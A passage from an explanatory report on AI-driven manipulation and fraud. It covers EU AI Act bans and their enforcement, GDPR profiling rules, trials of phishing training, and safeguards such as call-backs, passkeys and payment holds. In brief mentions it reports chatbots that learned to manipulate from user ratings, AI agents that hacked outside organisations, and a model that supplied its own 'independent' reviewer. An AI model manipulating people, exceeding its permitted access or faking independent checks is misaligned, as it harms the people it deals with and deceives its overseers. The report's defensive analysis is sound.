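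Neither ban forbids tailoring as such. Arthur Cox gives personalised recommendations based on transparent algorithms as an example of lawful persuasion. Both shop chatbots sell unnecessary warranties, and the one that tailors its pitch is no more illegal for doing so. One unnecessary warranty is hardly a significant harm, but a regulator might decide that a million of them are. The threshold of significant harm means that the bans restrict little helpful personalisation but also allow a good deal of petty exploitation.

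The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's ban on manipulation applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. This matters for chatbots that learn to manipulate from user ratings, like those Williams and colleagues trained. But a regulator would still have to show that the system changed what people did, which may require an experiment or the company's own records.

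The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the ban is broad enough to block some helpful uses. A European school normally can't use a tutoring program that reads frustration in pupils' faces, even if the program would respond only by slowing the lesson down.

### Enforcement, disclosure and data protection

National authorities enforce the bans and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* found no reports of formal enforcement by April 2026, and expected national checks and fines to start only that August. In September, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced that the agency had finished its first inspections for banned practices, including in telemarketing. By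 early December 2026, there was no public sign that any authority had penalised a company under either ban.

The European Commission has concentrated on other dangers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that on 2 August the Commission would gain powers to demand access to the most advanced models, and that its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many such incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices.

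The Act has also required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system since 2 August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December, and that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

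Disclosure places little burden on honest companies, but it doesn't stop persuasion. In the eight-week experiment, a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against people's views still changed those views substantially. Disclosure would do more against romance fraud, which depends on the victim believing their partner is human, but fraudsters won't comply.

Stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

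Data protection law comes closer to regulating the user model itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, interests or behaviour. A company needs a lawful ground to profile people, and a stronger one, such as explicit consent, to use data about their health, religion or sexuality. People can see and correct the data a company holds about them, and if they object to profiling for direct marketing, the company must stop.

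The GDPR has gaps in its protection against manipulation. Its restriction on fully automated decisions applies only to those with legal or similarly significant effects, which choosing the wording of a sales pitch will rarely have. Many users also click through consent requests without reading them. The rules may change too, since amendments were still awaiting approval in July 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

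### Teaching people to spot the message

Criminals ignore these laws, so potential targets also need protection. Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a hospital organisation. Its 19,789 employees received about one simulated email a month for eight months. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of lesson or, in the control group, only an error page.

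The average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the trained groups than in the control group. The choice of email mattered more. A message about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%, a difference 17 times as large as the benefit of training. Training had no clear effect on responses to the vacation email, which fooled 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group.

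The generic vacation email had a higher click rate than the 24% that a security researcher achieved in Germany with emails written by hand for each person. The two workforces may differ, but the comparison suggests that a defence aimed only at tailored messages would miss some of the most effective emails.

The result was poor partly because employees mostly ignored the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who left one unfinished, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either, since employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

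An earlier trial found that training may do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), 801 employees in the group with voluntary training pages clicked on two or more simulated phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without the pages. Some employees may have taken the training page as a sign that their employer's systems would protect them. A 2024 Leiden University analysis of 69 studies, described by Cybersecurity Dive, found that training improved knowledge and attitudes but barely changed behaviour.

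The most encouraging result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work, and the rate of successful attacks halved within six months. But every employee was in the programme, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also changed from month to month, with success rates ranging from 0% to 36%, so a switch to less convincing emails could have produced the same improvement.

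Repeated tests show which employees are most at risk. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 university employees over 17 simulated campaigns. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people, but a click followed by a lesson still raised the chance of clicking again by somewhere between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that explained the emotional pull of the email, or urged people to report such messages, largely removed this effect.

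An employer could use these records to give the most vulnerable staff better technical protection. A list of those staff is a user model built for defence, but it would be just as useful to an attacker who stole it.

Warning people in advance seems to help only a little. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up trial, also described by Ho and colleagues, in which employees who received only an email about the consequences of failing another test did as well as those who received training, so most of the benefit may come from the reminder. Some employees in the German experiment clicked despite a warning, and pop-ups did not eliminate the advantage of personality-matched political ads. Stronger warnings might work better, but they could also make people distrust genuine messages from their bank.

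Reporting works better against mass mailings than against tailored emails. About 5.6% of the emails in Hydari and colleagues' data led to a report. If 50 people receive the same email and each independently has that chance of reporting it, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them does. The company can then delete the other copies. If an AI system writes 50 different emails, one report may not help the company find the rest.

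### Procedures that ignore the message

Training relies on people to judge how convincing a message is, and better tailoring makes messages more convincing. Other safeguards work the same way however convincing the message is.

Suppose an accounts department has a rule that staff must ring a supplier back, on a number they already have, before changing the supplier's bank details. Staff follow the rule 95% of the time, however convincing the request. Every success rate in the earlier example then falls to a twentieth of what it was. The generic request succeeds 0.9% of the time instead of 18%, and the perfectly tailored one 1.4% instead of 27.5%, so the attacker's gain from knowing the target falls from 9.5 percentage points to about half a point. If staff ring back only when something looks wrong, they have no protection against a convincing request.

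The second channel must be one the attacker doesn't control. Claude Mythos 5 supplied its own "independent" reviewer, and scam operations fake faces on video calls. Calling back on a known number avoids both tricks. An attacker's best response is to talk someone out of following the rule, for example by claiming that the director is about to board a plane. Tailoring the appeal to the target then helps the attacker again, so the rule shouldn't allow exceptions for urgency. This delays every genuine request, including real emergencies.

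Phishing-resistant logins depend even less on the user's judgement. A hardware security key or a passkey (a similar credential stored on a phone or computer) works only at the web address where the user registered it. A fake bank page at another address gets no usable response, even if the customer believes the page is real. A six-digit code from a text message doesn't offer this protection, because the customer can type it into the fake page.

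Ho and colleagues suggest that hardware keys, and password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct site, may protect hospitals better than training does, though they acknowledge that these tools have practical problems. People lose keys, and an attacker may then target the help desk that restores access. No login method protects a victim of romance fraud, because the victim logs in properly and sends the money willingly.

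A delay on payments is more useful there, because it gives the victim time to talk to a relative or the bank. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days. But holds also delay honest payments. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 100 of them fraudulent. If it holds the riskiest 1% and catches half the fraud, it delays 9,950 honest payments, or 199 for each fraud it catches. Some of those may be house deposits. A patient fraudster can also coach the victim on what to tell the bank.

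AI tools that flag scams are less disruptive because they interrupt people only when something looks suspicious. They did well on phishing emails in small tests, but the content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested missed every romance-baiting conversation. Better tailoring may make these tools less effective because they analyze the message itself, though a tool that checks for requests to move money is harder to evade than one that checks for bad spelling.

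Fraud filters also have to read private messages. In a case against two phone companies, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, asked how they filtered text messages for fraud, how they stored the messages and which employees could see the contents (*Afslutning af tilsyn vedr. filtrering af SMS-beskeder*, 2026). A scam detector that runs on the customer's own phone could avoid much of that intrusion.

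| Safeguard | Step it blocks | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not inferring sensitive traits | Learning about the person | Weak; other clues often reveal the trait |
| Short retention and separate contexts | Keeping and combining information | Plausible, but effect on manipulation unmeasured |
| Letting users see, correct and delete the user model | Keeping and using information | Limited; tested on one older model |
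| Refusing to profile people for deception | Learning and writing | Weak; malicious requests can look innocent |
| Training against exploiting vulnerability | Choosing the message | Mixed; some methods only changed the form of manipulation |
| Watching accounts for targeting | Use on many people | Little public evidence |
| EU bans on manipulation and exploitation | Use by companies | Too early to judge; no known penalties |
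| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Gaining trust through a false identity | Weak; people still change their minds |
| Phishing training | Acting on the message | Strong evidence that the benefit is small |
| Advance warnings | Acting on the message | Moderate evidence of a small benefit |
| AI scam detection | Receiving or acting on the message | Promising for emails, poor for long conversations |
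| Confirmation through a second channel | Acting on the message | Strong in principle if staff follow the rule |
| Payment delays | Sending the money | Plausible; depends on what happens during the delay |
| Security keys and passkeys | Giving away a login | Strong; the protection doesn't depend on judgement |
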